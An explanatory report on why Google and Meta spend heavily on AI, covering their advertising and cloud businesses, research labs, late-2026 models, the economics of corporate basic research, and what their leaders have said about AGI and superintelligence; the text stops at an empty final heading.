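# Why Google and Facebook invest so heavily in AI, and whether their stated goals match their long-run ambitions

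## What are Google's and Facebook's AI programmes, and how do the companies earn their money?

Google and Facebook are American internet companies that earn most of their income by selling advertising. Google, which Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded in 1998, runs the world's most popular search engine, YouTube and the Android phone system. Since 2015 it has belonged to a parent company, Alphabet, which publishes the group's accounts. Facebook, which Mark Zuckerberg started in 2004 and which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, runs the Facebook social network, Instagram and WhatsApp. Both are platform companies, meaning that they run services billions of people use, mostly without paying, and sell access to those users. Both also run AI research programmes whose stated aim is a system at least as capable as people, and each plans to spend well over $100 billion on data centres, chips and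 other long-lived assets in 2026.

### How the advertising works

Alphabet's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $127.6 billion, of which $82 billion, or 64%, came from advertising, according to International Business Times UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026). Ads on Search and some smaller Google services brought in $63.4 billion and YouTube's ads $11.2 billion; the rest came from ads that Google places on other companies' sites and apps. Meta's revenue in the same quarter was about half as large, at $64.6 billion, according to The Business Times' *Meta boosts bet on AI with spending outlook, new stock class* (2026). Meta relies more on advertising than Google does, with ads making up about 98% of its revenue in 2024.

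A search advertiser bids on words. A shoe shop might offer up to $2 for each click from somebody who has typed "running shoes". When that search comes in, Google holds an auction among the interested advertisers, which takes a fraction of a second. The highest bid doesn't necessarily win, because advertisers pay by the click and an ad that nobody clicks earns nothing. Google instead ranks the ads by something close to $b \times p$, where $b$ is the bid and $p$ is the predicted probability that this person will click. (The real formula has more in it, including the quality of the page behind the ad, but this is its core.)

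An invented example shows why the prediction matters. Shop A bids $4 a click and has a predicted click rate of 2%, so showing its ad is worth 8 cents. Shop B bids $2 with a predicted rate of 5%, which makes 10 cents. B wins, and in the usual design it pays just enough to match A's 8 cents, which is $1.60 a click. But if A's true rate is 3%, its ad was really worth 12 cents. With the right prediction, A would have won at a price that matched B's 10 cents, and Google would have earned 10 cents on average from that search instead of 8. Correcting one prediction raises revenue by a quarter with the same shops and the same bids, and Google runs auctions like this billions of times.

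Facebook users mostly don't type queries, so advertisers can't bid on search terms. Instead, they choose an outcome, such as a purchase or an app installation, and set a budget. Meta's system estimates how likely each person is to take that action after seeing the ad, multiplies the estimate by the bid and adds a term for the ad's quality. Prediction matters more here than in search, where the query shows what the person is looking for.

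Those probabilities come from machine learning, in which a program works out its rules from data, in this case records of what people clicked and bought. The same technique ranks unpaid content. Google brought a learned model called RankBrain into search in 2015, partly to handle queries nobody had typed before, and added a language model, BERT, in 2019. On Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, recommendation usually takes two steps. A fast model cuts millions of posts or videos to a few hundred, and a slower one predicts the chances that the user will like each one, comment on it or watch it to the end. The feed then shows the items with the highest weighted total of these chances, with ads between them. Better recommendations keep people on the service longer, which leaves room for more ads. AI research was therefore paying for itself at both companies years before either offered a chatbot.

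### Cloud computing and chips

Unlike Meta, Google has a second large business, Google Cloud, which rents computing power and software to other organisations. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was $30.7 billion, double that of a year earlier and 24% of Alphabet's total, and its operating profit was $11.1 billion. International Business Times UK reports that Alphabet attributed the growth partly to sales of its tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google designs for the matrix multiplications that take up most of a neural network's computing time. Google has used TPUs in its own data centres since 2015 and has rented them to cloud customers since 2018. It now sells them too, and has been building up stock to do so.

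Meta also designs a chip, the MTIA, mainly for ranking and recommendation in its own data centres, but it has no chip business comparable to Google's and buys most of its AI hardware from suppliers such as Nvidia. Google has customers ready to rent any computing capacity its own products don't need, while Meta has had to find uses for its machines within the company.

That may soon change, as the Business Times reports that Zuckerberg has put CJ Desai in charge of a new enterprise platform that will sell access to Meta's models and AI services. Zuckerberg also wants to earn money from Muse, an AI agent that Meta launched in September 2026. An agent carries out tasks such as shopping or booking travel, rather than only answering questions as a chatbot does. He expects Muse to stay free for most people and to earn money from transaction fees paid by businesses, subscriptions for heavy users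 and paid tools for companies. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada used Muse in its first six weeks, but it needs a great deal of computing power, which is one reason Meta hasn't launched it everywhere.

### Who controls the companies

Founder voting control means that founders can decide shareholder votes while owning a minority of the stock. At both companies, the founders own a class of shares with ten votes each, while an ordinary share has one. Zuckerberg held 60.6% of Meta's votes with 13.4% of its shares on 1 October 2026, according to CNA's *Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares* (2026). At Alphabet, Page and Brin own most of the ten-vote class, which carries about 59% of the votes, based on the share counts in Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026).

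### The laboratories

Five units come up again and again in the history of the two programmes.

- Google Brain (2011). A few researchers, Jeff Dean and Andrew Ng among them, started it to find out what neural networks could do with the computing power of Google's data centres. Its methods soon went into speech recognition and translation.
- DeepMind (founded 2010, bought by Google in 2014). Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London to build general intelligence; Axios' *Meta's "general intelligence" quest* gives its mission as to "solve intelligence". Google paid a reported $650 million, according to ETV Bharat's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026).
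- Google DeepMind (2023). Google merged Brain and DeepMind so that one organisation would build its largest models. Koray Kavukcuoglu has run it since August 2026, when Hassabis became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist.
- Facebook AI Research, or FAIR (2013). Facebook hired Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, to set up a laboratory for long-term research that would publish its results.
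- Meta Superintelligence Labs (2025). Zuckerberg brought Meta's AI work together under Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data-labelling company Scale AI, to build what he calls personal superintelligence.

### Four terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is loosely defined as an AI system that matches people across most intellectual tasks. When Zuckerberg announced in January 2024 that AGI was Meta's long-term goal, Axios pointed out that neither Meta nor its rivals could define it clearly or say how they would know they had built it. Zuckerberg told the technology site The Verge that he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition" and that he cared most about breadth, meaning that a system should have many different abilities, including reasoning and intuition. A claim that AGI is near therefore means little unless the person making it explains what they mean by AGI.

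Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, and "personal superintelligence" is Meta's name for such a system serving one user. But Meta uses the phrase loosely. It scores its models on an internal Personal Superintelligence Index, which combines personal and knowledge work. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) reports that Muse Ember, the company's smallest model, scored 46.8. The index seems to measure how useful a model is as an assistant, a much lower bar than superintelligence, which nobody claims Ember has reached.

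A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time, so models lose the label as better ones appear. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index that gives a rough idea of how much models differ in capability. In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 61, which Google says placed it third overall, while Meta's Ember scored 36. Ember isn't a frontier model, and Meta promotes its low price rather than claiming that it is one.

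An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers set during training, are available for anyone to download and run. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines and lets customers use the model over the internet, for a fee or in exchange for their attention. The developer can change or withdraw a closed model later, but it can't recall open weights that people have already copied.

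### The models on offer in late 2026

Google's main family of AI models is Gemini 4. According to the Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*, Carbon is for the hardest and longest projects, Hydrogen is for quick everyday jobs, and Neon sits in between. Neon replaced Argon, the first Gemini 4 model, after seven weeks. Google says Neon costs 32% less per task than Carbon at its default setting, while Artificial Analysis puts the saving at about 17%. Neon's price per token (a piece of text, often part of a word) is higher than Carbon's promotional rate, so any saving depends on Neon using fewer tokens per task.

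The newest Gemini additions found for this report are Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate. GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini Update* (2026) reported them in early December, along with Gemini Tasks, a free agent for users in 190 countries outside the European Union. All the Gemini models are closed, but Google also has an open-weight family called Gemma.

Meta's family of AI models is called Muse. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced Muse Wonder and a fuller version, Muse Wonder Full, in October as the company's most capable models. Meta calls them frontier models, and The Business Times was right to make that conditional on outside testing. Muse Spark, the oldest of the family, runs the Muse agent. Muse Ember does the repetitive work that agents generate, such as extracting data from documents. Mint's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model* (2026) reports that Ember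 costs an estimated 14 cents per task on Artificial Analysis's tests, compared with $2.39 for Spark 1.3. Mint also notes that Google Cloud offers Ember, Spark and Wonder to its customers, so Google earns some money from its rival's models.

Meta was for some years the best-known publisher of open-weight models, with its Llama family. It now has both open-weight and closed models. Muse Glimmer, from August 2026, is open-weight, as the Hindustan Times reported that month in *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched*. The Wonder models are closed, according to IT之家's *Meta 推出基于 Muse Wonder 训练的现有模型专用版本，主动记忆与专注能力下放* (2026).

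### Timeline, 2011 to 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2011 | Google Brain begins work |
| December 2013 | Facebook announces FAIR under Yann LeCun |
| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind |
| October 2015 | Alphabet becomes Google's parent company |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, beats the Go champion Lee Sedol |
| May 2016 | Google makes the TPU public |
| June 2017 | Google researchers publish the transformer, the design behind today's language models |
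| February 2018 | Google starts renting TPUs to cloud customers |
| October 2021 | Facebook renames itself Meta |
| November 2022 | OpenAI, a rival developer, releases ChatGPT |
| February 2023 | Meta gives researchers the weights of the first Llama models |
| April 2023 | Google merges Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind |
| December 2023 | Google releases the first Gemini models |
| January 2024 | Zuckerberg names AGI as Meta's long-term goal |
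| April 2025 | Meta releases Llama 4 |
| June 2025 | Meta sets up Meta Superintelligence Labs |
| 8 April 2026 | Meta introduces Muse Spark |
| 5 August 2026 | Hassabis gives up the day-to-day running of Google DeepMind |
| August 2026 | Meta releases Muse Glimmer |
| September 2026 | Meta launches the Muse agent |
| About 1 October 2026 | Google introduces Gemini 4 Argon |
| 12 October 2026 | Meta releases Muse Wonder |
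| 21 October 2026 | Meta announces a class of non-voting shares |
| 9 November 2026 | Meta releases Muse Ember |
| 10 November 2026 | Google opens Gemini 4 Carbon to the public |
| 18 November 2026 | Google releases Gemini 4 Neon |
| Early December 2026 | Google launches Gemini 4 Live |

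## How does work for products differ from a programme aimed at general intelligence?

In product-driven work, a company chooses and judges research by what it adds to a present or planned product. In a general-intelligence programme, it chooses and judges research by progress towards AGI, whether or not any product needs it. Two engineers might train the same language model with the same code, one to catch more hate speech and the other to find out whether larger models reason better, and for months nobody could tell their work apart. If the model then stopped getting better at catching hate speech but kept getting better at reasoning, a product team would drop it, while a general-intelligence programme would buy more chips to continue the work.

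The difference between product work and a general-intelligence programme doesn't match the older distinction between applied and basic research. *Back to Basics* (Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde, 2019) uses the US National Science Foundation's definitions, under which applied research aims to meet a specific, recognised need and basic research seeks understanding without specific applications in mind. A general-intelligence programme fits neither definition well. Unlike basic research, it aims to build something definite, but nobody has to say in advance what customers would do with it. Much of the work is also engineering, such as keeping tens of thousands of chips running together, and a company needs the same engineering to serve a chatbot.

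### Why the two are hard to separate

Suppose a company scores each project by $(1-w)v + wg$, where $v$ is the project's value to products, $g$ is its contribution to AGI, and $w$, between 0 and 1, is the weight the company puts on AGI. A pure product company has $w = 0$. The scores below are invented.

| Project | Product value $v$ | Progress towards AGI $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Better ad-click predictor | 10 | 1 |
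| Larger language model | 8 | 8 |
| Game-playing agent | 1 | 9 |

If the company can fund two projects, it funds the language model whatever $w$ is, because the model scores 8 at every weight and at least one of the others always scores less. It also funds the ad-click predictor if $w$ is below about 0.53, or the game-playing agent if $w$ is above that. An outsider therefore can't infer anything about $w$ from the company's spending on language models, but can from its spending on projects that it would fund for only one of the two aims.

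Real language models come close to this middle case because all their uses share the most expensive step, in which the developer trains the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous number of documents. Adapting the model to particular jobs then costs comparatively little. For advertising, engineers use it to turn the words of an ad and the posts around it into lists of numbers, which the click predictor takes as extra inputs. For a chatbot, they train the same model further on examples of good answers. Researchers interested in general intelligence can test it on problems unlike anything in its training. The company could divide the training bill by how much each group uses the model, but that wouldn't show why it trained the model.

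Kahn (2020), in *Facebook wants better A.I. tools. But superintelligent systems?*, reports that Facebook used RoBERTa, a language model its researchers had developed, to detect hate speech and bullying, even in languages such as Burmese that have little digital text to learn from. Jerome Pesenti, who then ran Facebook's AI work, told Turck in *Facebook as an AI company* that his core team's role was to advance AI, and the first activity he listed was helping the product teams.

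The transformer, the 2017 design that today's language models share, is hard to classify as either product work or AGI research. Its inventors at Google tested it mainly on translation from English into German and French. Google already ran a widely used translation service, so the work met a recognised need, and the paper that introduced the design doesn't mention general intelligence. Its origins were closer to product work, but Google gave its researchers a good deal of freedom, so the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. The design wasn't specific to translation, though. Within a few years all the leading AGI programmes, including OpenAI's, had built on it, so it has probably done more for AGI than most research aimed at that goal.

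AlphaFold presents the opposite difficulty, because it belongs under neither heading. DeepMind built it to predict the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids, a problem biologists had worked on for about fifty years. No Google product needed it, and DeepMind gave away predicted structures for some 200 million proteins, so it wasn't product work in the narrow sense, although Alphabet later set up a drug-discovery company, Isomorphic Labs, to build on the same methods. AlphaFold also does little besides predict the structures of biological molecules, so it wasn't an obvious step towards a more general system. It fits the second half of DeepMind's mission, which *Inside big tech's quest for human-level A.I* (Kahn, 2020) gives as "to solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else".

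 It is good evidence that Alphabet would pay for work without a product, and weak evidence that AGI was the reason.

### Why profit-seeking companies fund research without a product

Companies were paying for research of uncertain use long before Google existed, and economists have asked why since the 1950s. This is puzzling because a company pays the whole cost of a discovery, while rivals and other industries can use much of the result for free. Akcigit and colleagues, who fitted a model to data on French firms from 2000 to 2006, estimate that firms don't take into account 68% of what their basic research contributes to other industries.

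The economist Richard Nelson argued in a 1959 article that firms with many products have more reason to fund basic research. Nobody can predict which product a discovery will improve, so a firm with many products has a good chance of using it, while a firm with only one probably won't benefit. One of his examples was the chemical company DuPont, which let Wallace Carothers explore a new field of chemistry with no practical objective, and the work led to nylon. Akcigit and colleagues found the same pattern in France, where firms active in more industries devoted a larger share of their research to basic work. On this argument, Google, with search, phones, video and cloud computing, had a better commercial reason for open-ended AI research than Facebook, which earned nearly all its money from ads. But an advance in machine learning could still have many uses at Facebook, because ranking, ad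 prediction, translation and moderation all draw on the same methods.

AcaWiki's *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?* summarises the reasons that another economist, Nathan Rosenberg, added in 1990. A company may have to do its own research to keep up with findings elsewhere. Its staff may make basic discoveries by accident while working on practical problems. Research can also persuade buyers that the company is competent, which Rosenberg thought mattered in unusual markets such as sales to governments. Google seems to have gained a similar benefit to its reputation. Chris Nicholson, who ran an AI company, called the purchase of DeepMind "the best marketing spend Google ever made", and David Smith, an analyst at Gartner, told Kahn that looking like a leader in AI helps a company sell cloud services and recruit engineers.

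Rosenberg doubted that anyone could sort research by the motives of the people doing it. According to him, Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson were doing astrophysics at Bell Labs because it was relevant to microwave transmission and communications satellites, even though the astronomy that won them a Nobel prize seems very remote from business.

Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, is the closest historical comparison for Google's and Facebook's laboratories. *The Link Between Science and Invention* (Nelson, 1962) examines how Bell Labs invented the transistor. About 85% of its scientists and engineers developed specific devices and systems. The other 15%, some 500 people, did research, much of it with no practical objective. The programme that led to the transistor began in 1946. Its early reports gave the purpose as learning more about semiconductors and didn't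 mention amplifiers, although William Shockley, one of the scientists, hoped to make one. His first design failed, and experiments meant to explain why unexpectedly produced the first working transistor.

Nelson argued that a company with many technologies does better to choose basic research by its scientific promise than by the particular invention it might produce. Bell Labs more or less did this. Its president, James Fisk, saw "no difference between good science and good science relevant to our business". Management kept the research near communications mainly through its choice of fields, employing few organic chemists and no geneticists. Within those limits, scientists picked their own problems. This freedom helped attract scientists who would have worked at no other industrial laboratory, even though salaries weren't especially high.

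Researchers' freedom and years of work without a product don't by themselves prove that Google or Facebook wants AGI for its own sake, because AT&T, a telephone company, offered the same at Bell Labs. The comparison is limited, because Bell's researchers weren't all trying to build one particular thing, and their salaries and equipment cost AT&T far less, relative to its business, than data centres and chips now cost Google and Meta. Nelson came to think that the line between curiosity and usefulness was blurred in most fields. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) wrote that his transistor study had rid him of the idea that basic researchers take no interest in applications, and he placed computer science among the fields that pursue deep understanding in order to solve practical problems.

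American companies have since moved away from research of this kind. *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2019) reports that research, as opposed to development, fell from about 30% of US business spending on R&D in 1985 to below 20% in 2015. AT&T parted with Bell Labs in 1996, and DuPont closed its central laboratory in 2016. Research takes years and non-experts can't judge its progress, so a laboratory survives only if the company shields it from the short-term demands of the business divisions. But a laboratory that is shielded too well has little connection to the business. Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto built the first personal computer with a graphical interface, but Xerox profited mainly from inventions close to its core business, such as the laser printer. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi conclude that large firms value the patents that science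 produces, but not the ability to do science.

Google and Facebook set up their AI laboratories against this trend, but that need not mean they had an unusual motive. Arora and colleagues also expect companies to keep investing in research where they own special equipment or data and can stop rivals from taking too much of the benefit. Both companies had vast data centres and records of what billions of people clicked. By the same reasoning, they would be expected to publish less once rivals began to profit from their papers.

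### Four meanings of "goal"

A company's goal can mean its public statements, its leader's private beliefs, how it allots budgets, or what it ends up doing. According to Kahn, these differed at Facebook by 2020. Yann LeCun had set up FAIR with the explicit goal of creating human-like intelligence. Pesenti told Kahn "I don't believe in AGI" and preferred narrower targets, such as software that learns from less data. That was a public remark, and Zuckerberg's private view may have differed. Mike Schroepfer, the chief technology officer, judged the laboratory by its effect on products, though with more patience than he would have shown a product team, so the basis for its budget was commercial. FAIR had produced a good deal that Facebook used every day, including automatic translation and PyTorch, a programming tool for machine learning. Crises over hate speech and disinformation had also given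 it urgent moderation work that wasn't part of its founding aim.

The gap can run the other way. Bell's semiconductor programme had a stated purpose much broader than the amplifier Shockley was hoping for.

Which meaning matters depends on whose beliefs can set the budget. Zuckerberg runs Meta and controls its votes, so his private view of AGI can determine the budget within weeks. At Alphabet, Page and Brin control the votes but let others run the company, so an outsider has to consider the beliefs of several people.

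A company doesn't need a single motive to invest. Spending goes ahead if enough decision-makers agree to it, and their reasons can differ. A founder may want to build AGI, while the finance chief expects better ads and the researchers want larger experiments. If they all back the same data centre, there may be no fact about which reason was the real one. Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, described a similar split to Kahn. He thought some researchers at DeepMind and Google Brain genuinely wanted AGI, while Alphabet cared mostly about better narrow systems. Such a disagreement can stay hidden for years, until, say, ad revenue falls, the data centre no longer pays for itself, and someone has to overrule someone else.

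### What an outsider can observe

The table lists six markers that bear on whether products or AGI is the main aim. For each marker, it gives two invented probabilities: the chance of seeing the marker if AGI is the main aim, and the chance if products are. The ratio is the first probability divided by the second. A marker with a ratio near 1 hardly helps to distinguish the two aims.

| Marker | Product aim | AGI aim | Ratio |
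|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers set their own priorities | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.75 |
| Most research computing goes to work no product needs | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| The laboratory publishes its main results | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The company tolerates years of losses without product duties | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 |
| The laboratory hires from fields remote from the products | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Products give way when the aims conflict | 0.1 | 0.6 | 6 |

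The ratio on research priorities is low because of Bell Labs. An AGI programme may also need central direction, since a company that bets on one huge model can't let every researcher choose their own projects. Koray Kavukcuoglu told Kahn in 2020 that DeepMind didn't start from product problems, but a group within DeepMind was already passing useful results to the rest of Alphabet.

The division of computing power between products and research is better evidence, because a company gives up revenue when it uses chips for research experiments instead of serving ads or cloud customers. But companies rarely publish the split, and training a large language model would count as both product work and research.

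An outsider can infer very little about a laboratory's goals from whether it publishes. Commercial laboratories and those pursuing AGI both publish to attract scientists and stay in touch with universities. Either may stop when competitors start to benefit, and a laboratory pursuing AGI may also withhold results it considers dangerous.

A company's willingness to fund a laboratory at a loss is stronger evidence that it is pursuing general intelligence than its hiring is, provided that the laboratory has no product duties in the meantime. Many companies lose money for years on a product they expect to sell, as an ordinary investment. A neuroscientist or pure mathematician is an unusual hire for an advertising business, but a leading machine-learning researcher is valuable under either aim, and a huge salary mostly reflects how many rivals wanted the same person.

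A company's priorities are clearest when product work and research on general intelligence directly conflict, because it can't satisfy both aims. It might delay a product launch so that researchers can keep their chips, or take the chips away for the launch. Outsiders seldom hear about these decisions. A single case may reflect a temporary emergency, so a pattern across several is much stronger evidence.

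### Combining the evidence

Bayes' rule gives the method for combining markers. It multiplies the odds held before seeing a piece of evidence by that evidence's ratio:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{chance of the evidence under the AGI aim}}{\text{chance of the evidence under the product aim}}$$

This example again uses invented figures and starts with even odds between a product aim and an AGI aim. Heavy data-centre spending has a probability of 0.8 under a product aim and 0.9 under an AGI aim, a ratio of 1.125, which raises the probability of the AGI aim from 50% to 53%. Tolerating years of losses without requiring product work has probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, a ratio of 3. Together they give odds of $1.125 \times 3 = 3.375$ to 1 in favour of the AGI aim, or about 77%. Nearly all of the increase comes from the losses, because both aims call for heavy spending,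 however large it is.

The result depends heavily on the starting probability and the evidence. Someone who started with a 25% probability that the company was aiming at AGI would end at 53% on the same evidence. If the company had instead given the laboratory product duties or stopped funding it at a loss, the second ratio would be $0.4/0.8 = 0.5$, and someone who started at even odds would end at 36%.

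Multiplying the ratios is also valid only if the markers are independent among companies with the same aim. Suppose every company willing to tolerate such losses also spends heavily on data centres, whatever its aim. Then the spending adds no evidence beyond the losses, so the combined ratio is 3 and the probability is 75%. The drop is small because the spending was weak evidence in the first place.

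Overlap between two stronger markers lowers the probability more. The table's figures for tolerated losses and researchers' freedom multiply to 5.25, which gives a probability of 84%. But a laboratory without product duties will usually let its researchers set the priorities, since it has no product manager to do so. If the freedom always comes with the lack of duties, the two markers count as one piece of evidence and the probability falls back to 75%.

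Wealth can weaken the result further. A company with enormous advertising profits and a founder who can't be outvoted may tolerate losses that would close a laboratory elsewhere, even if it only wants better products. Suppose that for such companies the chance of tolerated losses is 0.45 under a product aim and 0.7 under an AGI aim, with the spending figures unchanged. The combined ratio is then only 1.75, and the probability of the AGI aim is 64%. Alphabet and Meta are both such companies, so their tolerance of a laboratory's losses is weaker evidence of an AGI aim than it would be at an ordinary firm.

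## What have the two companies said they are aiming at?

Google's founders have talked about building artificial intelligence since 2000, when the company was two years old. Facebook opened a laboratory with that aim in 2013, but Mark Zuckerberg didn't make artificial general intelligence (AGI) the goal of the whole company until January 2024. The two companies also tell investors different things. In 2026 Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, opened his reports to investors with revenue and wrote to staff about AGI, while Zuckerberg promised superintelligence to investors too.

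### Google's founders and the ultimate search engine

In October 2000, the Academy of Achievement, an American nonprofit that introduces students to prominent people, asked Page what he saw himself doing in ten or twenty years. "Artificial intelligence would be the ultimate version of Google," he replied (Academy of Achievement, *Larry Page*). He meant a search engine that would understand everything on the web and exactly what the user wanted, and return the right thing. He said Google was nowhere near that but could get closer step by step, and that he found the work very interesting intellectually. Fortune (2025), which dates the interview, reports that Google then had about a quarter of the search market and, by Page's account, $80 million a year in advertising revenue.

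Page saw the best possible product and general intelligence as the same thing, so he didn't have to choose between them. He would have to choose only once further improvements cost more than they earned.

Page linked AI to Google's official mission to organise the world's information and make it universally accessible and useful. O'Reilly's *Google Speaks* quotes him telling an audience at Stanford in May 2002 that Google would fulfil its mission only when its search engine was "AI-complete". Computer scientists call a problem AI-complete if solving it would require building a machine as intelligent as a person.

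Page went further in 2007, telling a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science that some people at Google were trying to build artificial intelligence on a large scale, and that he didn't think it was far off. He expected it to take a lot of computing power rather than clever algorithms, because human DNA, which he treated as a person's programming, compresses to about 600 megabytes, less than a modern operating system. The argument is weak because much of what an adult's brain can do comes from years of learning that isn't in the DNA. But the belief that computing power matters most is now common at AI companies, and Page held it long before Google was spending heavily on AI.

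When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the laboratory already had a more explicit aim, to "solve intelligence", and Hassabis has hardly changed the wording since. At Google's developer conference in May 2024, he said the goal was AGI, which he defined as a system with "human-level cognitive capabilities" (Li, 2025, *Sergey Brin says 'final race to A.G.I. is afoot'*). In February 2026 he repeated the mission on a business podcast and compared his laboratory to a nuclear power plant plugged into the rest of Google (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead*). He presented the laboratory there both as a route to general intelligence and as a supplier to Search and YouTube.

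Pichai's slogan, "AI first", was less ambitious. In Alphabet's annual letter to shareholders in April 2016, he predicted that the world would move from "mobile first" to "AI first". He used the slogan again in May 2017, when he told developers that Google was rethinking all its products. The slogan described how Google would build products and didn't commit the company to AGI. The letter's example was an assistant that helps people through their day. AGI had been the mission of a laboratory that Google owned, but by December 2024 Google was using the term itself. Li notes that the company wrote of building towards AGI when it announced Gemini 2.0, its main AI model.

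### What Google's leaders told staff and students

Brin's February 2025 memo to the Gemini team is the most direct statement from a Google founder. The New York Times' *Google's Sergey Brin Asks Workers to Spend More Time In the Office* (2025) first reported it, and Google declined to comment. The Verge's *Google's cofounder tells AI staff to stop 'building nanny products'* includes the full text.

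Brin wrote in a memo that "the final race to AGI is afoot" and that Google had everything it needed to win if its staff worked much harder, suggesting about 60 hours a week. He expected AGI to come when AI began to improve itself, at first with a lot of human help, so he considered the models' ability to write code most important. He also wanted capable products with fewer filters. He didn't mention revenue, customers or advertising. Brin had a board seat but no executive post, but he and Page control Alphabet's votes, so staff had reason to take him seriously.

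In May 2025 Brin made the same claim in public. VentureBeat reported that he appeared unannounced at Google's developer conference and said Google would build the first AGI. Hassabis was more cautious and thought AGI might take one or two more breakthroughs.

Brin sounded much less certain in December 2025, when he spoke to engineering students at Stanford. According to the transcript in Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025), he said nobody knew whether intelligence has a ceiling, or what a machine might do that a person can't. He described using AI to choose gifts and get an overview of chip design, and said it makes individuals more capable. He also said that algorithms had contributed more to progress than computing power, which he called the dessert after the main course. None of this contradicts the memo, since someone can race to develop AI without knowing how capable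 it can become. But a manager who wants staff to work longer hours has more reason to stress the race than a guest answering students' questions about their careers.

*The next chapter of our AI momentum*, which Google published on 5 August 2026, contains messages to staff from Pichai and Hassabis about Hassabis's change of job. Both men treated AGI as a serious prospect. Pichai called the work of shaping it "vitally important to Alphabet and humanity", and Hassabis wrote that he had been working towards AGI all his life and felt it was close. Yet most of Pichai's message was about products and models, including the Gemini app's 950 million monthly users, and Hassabis ended his by praising Google's position as a business. Google put both messages on its blog, so the two men were also writing for investors and journalists.

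### Facebook and Meta, 2012 to 2025

Before Facebook went public in 2012, Zuckerberg wrote in a letter to prospective investors that the company had a social mission, to make the world more open and connected. That mission did not involve AI. He also wrote that Facebook made money in order to build better services, rather than the other way round.

Mike Schroepfer, then Facebook's chief technology officer, told Kahn that the company had also long avoided research without a product, and that setting up FAIR in 2013 was a big change. LeCun's aim of human-like intelligence was the laboratory's, not the company's.

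In 2020 Pesenti, then head of Facebook's AI work, rejected the term AGI. He objected first that human intelligence isn't a single, general-purpose system. He also disliked the term's association with debates about the Singularity, the supposed moment when machines surpass people. He may have been rejecting the word more than the ambition, because he wanted software that could transfer skills from one task to another, which other researchers would call a step towards generality. Still, Facebook didn't think it had to promise AGI in 2020, even though it was competing with DeepMind and OpenAI for researchers.

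Zuckerberg reversed this in January 2024, when he said that Meta's long-term vision was to build AGI and release it as open source so that everyone could benefit. He told The Verge that Meta had concluded that the products it wanted to build needed general intelligence, and that it was worth saying so because many of the best researchers want to work on ambitious problems. On this account, AGI is a means to better products, and the announcement was partly meant to attract researchers. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a very different impression at Davos the same week. Axios quotes him saying that he'd be happy if, by the end of his career, AI was as smart as a cat.

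Eighteen months later, Meta was calling its aim superintelligence. In *Personal Superintelligence*, published on 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that it was "now in sight" because Meta's AI systems had begun to improve themselves, though slowly. He promised everyone a system that would know them well and help them reach their own goals. He said that others in the industry, whom he did not name, wanted instead to automate all valuable work and leave people to live on the proceeds. He also predicted that devices such as glasses, which see and hear what the wearer does, would become people's main computers. Meta sells such glasses, so part of his vision was a plan for its own products.

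The main change between 2024 and 2025 was that Zuckerberg went from offering the technology itself, for anyone to download, to offering a personal service that Meta would run. In 2025 he also said that Meta would be careful about what it released as open source.

### The essay of August 2026

Zuckerberg's fullest account of his aims is *The Future is for Everyone*, Meta's essay of 10 August 2026. Its first aim is individual empowerment. Everyone would have an agent working day and night on their health, career, finances and relationships. Zuckerberg argued that because people disagree about what makes a good life, each person, rather than a few experts or the system itself, should direct superintelligence.

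The second is invention, which he expected to matter more than automation. He reasoned that a person can ask only so many questions in a day, but a superintelligence could invent an unlimited number of useful things for them. His examples included new drugs and the crystal structures that Meta's researchers were designing for augmented-reality glasses.

The third aim is wide distribution. Meta would offer free versions to billions of people and charge those who wanted more computing power a price set by auction. Zuckerberg also defended wide distribution as a way of keeping AI safe.

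This essay describes superintelligence as valuable for what people can do with it. Hassabis also treats intelligence as a means, since his mission is to solve it in order to solve everything else. In public, neither man presents general intelligence as worth having for its own sake. Page came closest in 2000, when he said the work was interesting in itself.

PPC Land, a trade publication that covers online advertising, counted 6,542 words in the essay and found no use of the word "advertising". "Facebook", "Instagram", "profit" and "subscription" don't appear either. Leaving out advertising is striking for a company that gets nearly all its revenue from ads, and a reader who knew nothing else about Meta couldn't tell from the essay how it makes money.

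The omission doesn't show that Zuckerberg has lost interest in earning money. The auction for computing power would bring in revenue, and an agent that buys ingredients for its user, as his own does, could earn Meta a fee from shops. He did make one promise that might cost Meta money. He wants agents to have a private mode in which even Meta couldn't see the user's information, so it couldn't use that information to target ads.

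The essay's intended readers also help to explain why he left out advertising. Axios' *Zuckerberg* notes that the essay came out while policymakers were debating how much control to take over powerful models. Much of it makes proposals to government on data centres, export controls and the review of new models. He was asking lawmakers not to delay his products, so he had little reason to bring up advertising, which has drawn years of criticism of Meta over privacy.

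### What investors hear

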